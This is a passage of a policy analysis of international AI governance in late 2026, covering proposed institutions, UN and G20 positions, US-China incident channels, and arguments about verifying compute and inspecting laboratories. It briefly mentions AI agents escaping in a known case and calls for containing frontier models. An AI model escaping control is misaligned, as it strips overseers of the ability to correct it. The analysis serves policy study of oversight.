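| Form | Access to leading developers | Legitimacy | Speed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China arrangement | Potentially deep, since both home governments take part | Low in other countries | Fast once the two leaders agree | Either power |
| Club of allied institutes | Good for American models while Washington allows it; none in China | Good among members, low elsewhere | Fastest, because it partly exists | The United States |
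| Treaty agency open to all | Depends on whether both powers join and what they concede | Highest | Slowest | Any state whose ratification the treaty requires; a permanent Security Council member, over penalties |
| Certification of regulators | Indirect; national regulators see the companies | Fairly high if many countries share control | Moderate; a small group could start without a treaty | Nobody formally, but it would be weak without the largest markets |

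A US-China arrangement could handle the largest training runs while a certifying body spread basic rules elsewhere. The certifying body would need lawyers to audit licensing offices, and the US-China arrangement would need engineers to check training runs.

### What governments and companies asked for in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an institution that would set standards, help with verification, and convene countries when AI systems reached agreed levels of capability. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The two leaders also wanted compulsory testing before release and independent audits. They asked UN members to work towards the institution, so the difficult questions of entry and secrecy are still to be negotiated.

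Two days later, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control the technology, and urged each country to regulate for itself (Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026)). He had told the council much the same a year earlier (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The Hugging Face break-in, which happened between the two speeches, evidently did not change this position.

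China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to protect their technological lead, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China sounds much more favourable to international rules than the United States does. But the reported parts of the speech don't commit China to admitting inspectors, and it risks little by supporting global rules while Washington is blocking them.

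The other three permanent members were divided. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted governments to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, as Xinhua reported in Chinese. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. A treaty agency that relied on the Security Council would therefore need the consent of at least two governments that want control to stay national, those of the United States and Russia.

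OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more than Washington was offering. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and a fast system for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for similar reporting, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and stronger systems for evaluation and verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). These requests are serious because common rules would bind the two companies as well as their competitors. Neither man's reported requests included a right for international inspectors to enter a laboratory.

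Roughly 400 people from 34 countries signed the open letter of 13 October, which called for developers to keep frontier models at first on computers cut off from outside networks. The signatories wanted companies to adopt strict containment immediately rather than wait for the international body they proposed. Days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, and a government that believes its own law is enough has less reason to work on a new organisation.

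Britain plans to make AI the main subject of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, and is small enough for real negotiation, but it works by consensus and has no permanent staff. It could endorse common tests or definitions, but another organisation would have to do the checking.

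On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). By early December, no government had published a treaty text, and neither the United States nor China had offered to admit international inspectors.

### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

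The United States and China have made more progress in private than at the UN, though they had little to build on. Their first official AI talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The most significant was a joint statement in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Official talks then lapsed until the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to revive them.

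On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a channel for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That made agreement easier, but it set aside the most valuable thing the US could offer in return for inspections. Five days later the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments have not settled on a name for the subject, which the American statement calls "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese statement calls AI.

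Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would resemble the work on shared test methods that an international body might do early, and it requires no access to either country's laboratories.

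When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see inside a command centre during an operation. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China was threatening to retaliate.

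The US government therefore seems to object less to discussing AI risks with a rival than to giving a global organisation authority over American companies. This makes a two-power arrangement the most likely starting point. It would still be far from a verification system, since the dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views and none of the agreements so far includes a way to check compliance.

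### What a scientific panel can do without entering a laboratory

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published its first global assessment in 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres says the assessment gives every country the same evidence. A small country without AI experts can read it instead of having to choose between American and Chinese accounts of the danger.

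The panel could also help prepare for verification. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, has asked for a common definition of an AI incident, which both the US-China channel and a public register would need. Panel members could assess which verification methods work against which kinds of cheating, or propose the capability levels at which the Norwegian-Finnish institution would convene governments. The seismologists of the 1970s and 1980s did similar work before test-ban negotiations began. Even Kratsios gave an argument for such work when he told the Security Council that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand.

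But the panel depends on published research and whatever companies choose to share, so it can explain how agents escaped in a known case but can't find out whether a developer is hiding another, or settle an American accusation that a Chinese company has broken a limit. Its results go to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet once a year. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States opposed UN governance of AI when the dialogue launched in 2025.

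Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that the UN needs people who can examine an AI laboratory's work. He proposes building a small evaluation unit from existing UN resources, such as the organisation's computing centre. Developers would give the unit the same voluntary access they already give Britain and the United States, and the other 191 countries would get some of the same assurance. A company might agree because a UN test would reassure customers in many countries at once.

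The unit would be cheap and quick to set up, but it would have the same problem as AISI and less support in Washington. Accascina answers that an agency for inspecting nuclear plants also looked impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA opened. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the superpowers accepted an agency that mostly inspected other countries, while the obstacle in AI is getting inspectors into their own laboratories.

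### The sceptics' case

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be practically impossible. The most advanced work may be secret, the technology has a huge number of users, and the same software serves civilian and military purposes. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a stolen copy could be used in places inspectors don't know about.

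Better algorithms add to the difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. With the same chips and training time:

chips needed after n years = chips needed now ÷ 3ⁿ

If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, it will need about 41 in five years. Inspectors can find a building with 10,000 chips by its electricity use, but they have little hope of finding every room that holds 41.

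American politics is another obstacle. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, calls a treaty "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can stop any treaty, and in 1999 the Senate voted down the nuclear test ban treaty. Harris and his brother Edouard, who interviewed experienced arms control negotiators, expect a deal only after a disaster. They gave Shapira, who hosts a debate programme on AI risk, the example of a month-long power failure that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They also say the United States lacks the technology to be confident that China had stopped.

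The most serious objection is that there may be no terms that both the United States and China would accept. The United States is ahead, so it has reason to refuse an agreement that would close the gap. Chinese inspectors in California would probably learn more than American inspectors in Beijing, and Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

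### Why some agreement might still be possible

Kozyulin's argument is strongest against a complete ban, but most proposals start with the largest data centres and training runs, which few organisations can afford and outsiders can often see. In five years, the most advanced model will probably still need a very large site, even if 41 chips are by then enough to reproduce today's. A verification body could therefore keep checking the most advanced models but lose track of others with older abilities. Some of these would still be dangerous, for example because they could help someone make biological weapons.

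To slow the spread itself, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Many governments that would accept a count of their chips would refuse to have their scientists monitored as well.

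The Senate is less of a barrier than Harris suggests, because governments can agree on much without a treaty. The US-China incident channel needed no ratification. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on American and Soviet missiles by ordinary majorities in both houses. Trager and colleagues point out that the OSCE, which monitors elections across Europe, has no founding treaty. But the next president could more easily abandon an informal agreement, and Congress would still have to pass a law before foreign inspectors could enter an unwilling company.

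The leading country also has reasons to want inspections. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government that wanted more time to make its models safe would need China to slow down too, and would need proof that it had. Losing control of an AI system would also hurt the country where it happened first, which might well be the leader. This argument depends on both governments taking the danger seriously. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve America's lead, so for now he seems to worry more about losing the race than about the danger.

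Reciprocal inspection could make the exchange fairer if it began with information that both sides value about equally, such as chip counts. American inspectors would learn how much computing power China had gathered despite export controls, which American officials badly want to know, and Chinese inspectors would learn little about how American models work. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Specialists from both sides already cooperate, as in the Safe AI Forum's joint survey of verification methods.

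Goldstein and Salib would have the United States threaten to restrict trade unless China accepted mutual limits. The threat might work, since China wants chips and export markets. It could also convince Beijing that the agreement was another way to hold China back. China responded to the November chip rules by threatening countermeasures, not by offering inspections.

Countries without frontier developers have the most to gain from a wider body, because they face the risks and currently have little say. Trager and colleagues propose giving them certified products and expert help at low cost. Aviation has a precedent for this kind of help. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

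They could also contribute to verification. The Lowy Institute says Australia could test verification equipment in some of its 160 data centres. Early research suggests that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Australia also hosts 21 stations and laboratories of the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, which gave it technical skill and political standing in nuclear arms control even though it has no nuclear weapons.

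The EU, Japan, India and Brazil cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to admit inspectors, so their best means of pressure is probably their markets. If they all refused to buy models from uncertified countries, developers would have a commercial reason to ask their own governments to seek certification. A buyer that refused alone would mostly deprive itself of good software, so the buyers would have to agree among themselves first.
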